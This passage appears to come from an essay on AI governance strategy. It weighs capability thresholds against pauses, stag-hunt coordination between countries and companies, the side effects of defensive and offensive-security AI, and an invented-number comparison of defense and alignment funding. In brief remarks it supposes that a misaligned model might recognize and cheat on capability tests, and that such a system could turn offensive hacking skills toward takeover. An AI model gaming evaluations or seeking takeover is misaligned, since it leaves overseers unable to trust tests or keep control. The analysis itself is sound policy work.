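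Amodei wants such rules in law but opposes a complete halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that, rather than cap computing power, he would prefer to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Buterin's brake, by contrast, needs no judgment about any particular model. Thresholds are less disruptive, but they rely on tests that a capable misaligned model might recognize and cheat on.

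OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own figures. It complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Companies thus face the same stag hunt as countries, and voluntary pauses of a few weeks don't resolve it.

### What the defenses could cost

Defensive work can also make the single-winner case more dangerous. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post by otto.barten, suggests that if defensive AI gives defenders a decisive advantage in the most important fields, it may reduce the need for measures that are hard to negotiate, such as pauses. That would be welcome if the defenses worked against the strongest system, but if people wrongly believed they did, they would give up a pause without gaining the protection they expected.

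Even real protection can weaken the case for restraint. In the stag hunt above, suppose better defenses lower the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points whenever either country rushes, but leave the 10 percent risk unchanged when both go slowly. A country should then go slowly only if it is at least 70 percent confident that its rival will, up from 46 percent. A race would be less deadly but more likely. Defenses that stop small attacks without anyone noticing could have a similar effect by depriving the public of warnings, so companies should have to report serious incidents even when nobody gets hurt.

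A second problem is that some defensive work helps both sides. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that traditional security assumes attackers can't afford to breach several layers of protection at every target. AI may make that affordable, so the paper proposes giving defenders AI with offensive skills to find the weaknesses first. This approach is sensible against criminals, but a misaligned system could use those skills too. If the work made takeover eight times harder but also made AI four times better at it, the net gain would be one doubling of difficulty instead of three, and the delay would fall from twelve months to four.

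Secure data centers create a related problem. Carlsmith considers the standoff proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to protect their AI projects from sabotage. Successful cyber defense would give them that protection. He mentions the opposite approach, in which countries agree to build data centers that others could attack if cooperation broke down. Supporters of d/acc generally favor more security, but here they should probably insist that people keep a physical way to shut down the largest AI projects.

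Money and talent are limited as well. A ventilation engineer who installs filters probably wouldn't have worked on alignment otherwise, so a lot of biological defense work takes little away from alignment. Security experts, computing power and the attention of senior officials are harder to share between the two. Carlsmith also disagrees with campaigners at the opposite extreme, who want the AI safety community to all but abandon technical work and promote restraint.

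### Comparing two programs

Suppose a government can fund one of two programs, with all numbers here invented for illustration. The first, a defense program, lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points in a contested world and by 1 point in a single-winner world. The second pays for alignment research and preparations for a pause, and lowers the risk by 1 point in a contested world and by 4 points in a single-winner world.

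If the chance of a contested world is p, the defense program gains 4p + (1 − p) points on average, and the alignment program gains p + 4(1 − p). At a 50 percent chance, each gains 2.5 points. At 10 percent, defense gains 1.3 and alignment 3.7. At 90 percent, defense gains 3.7 and alignment 1.3.

The tie at 50 percent comes from the symmetry of the invented numbers. Changing one assumption at a time better shows which ones matter.

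| Assumption | Chance of a contested world above which defense is the better choice |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 50% |
| Defense achieves nothing in the single-winner case | 57% |
| Defense adds 1 point of risk there through false security | 63% |
| People use the delay well, so defense gains 2 points there | 40% |
| Alignment and pausing gain only 1.5 points there | 14% |

The last assumption matters by far the most. Someone who thinks that alignment is nearly hopeless and that governments will never agree to a pause should favor defense even if a contested world is quite unlikely, while someone who expects both to go well should favor it only if a contested world is at least as likely as not. People who argue about d/acc usually focus on how well the defenses would work, but they may disagree more about how well the alternatives would work.

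A government can divide its budget between alignment and defense. If the benefit of each program grows with the square root of the spending, half the money buys about 70 percent of the benefit. An even split gains about 3.5 points whether the chance of a contested world is 10, 50 or 90 percent. At 10 percent, spending everything on alignment gains only slightly more, 3.7 points, and the best division still gives defense about a ninth of the money. A comment on otto.barten's post recommends planning for both possibilities because nobody agrees on whether offense or defense will win, and these figures support that advice.

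The comparison treats the chance of a contested world as fixed, although people can change it. Keeping companies' leads small, limiting how quickly AI improves itself, and protecting models from theft could all make a single winner less likely. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent in a contested world and 50 percent with a single winner, raising the chance of a contested world from 50 to 60 percent would lower the overall risk from 30 to 26 percent. That 4-point reduction is as large as the one either program achieves in the world where it works best.
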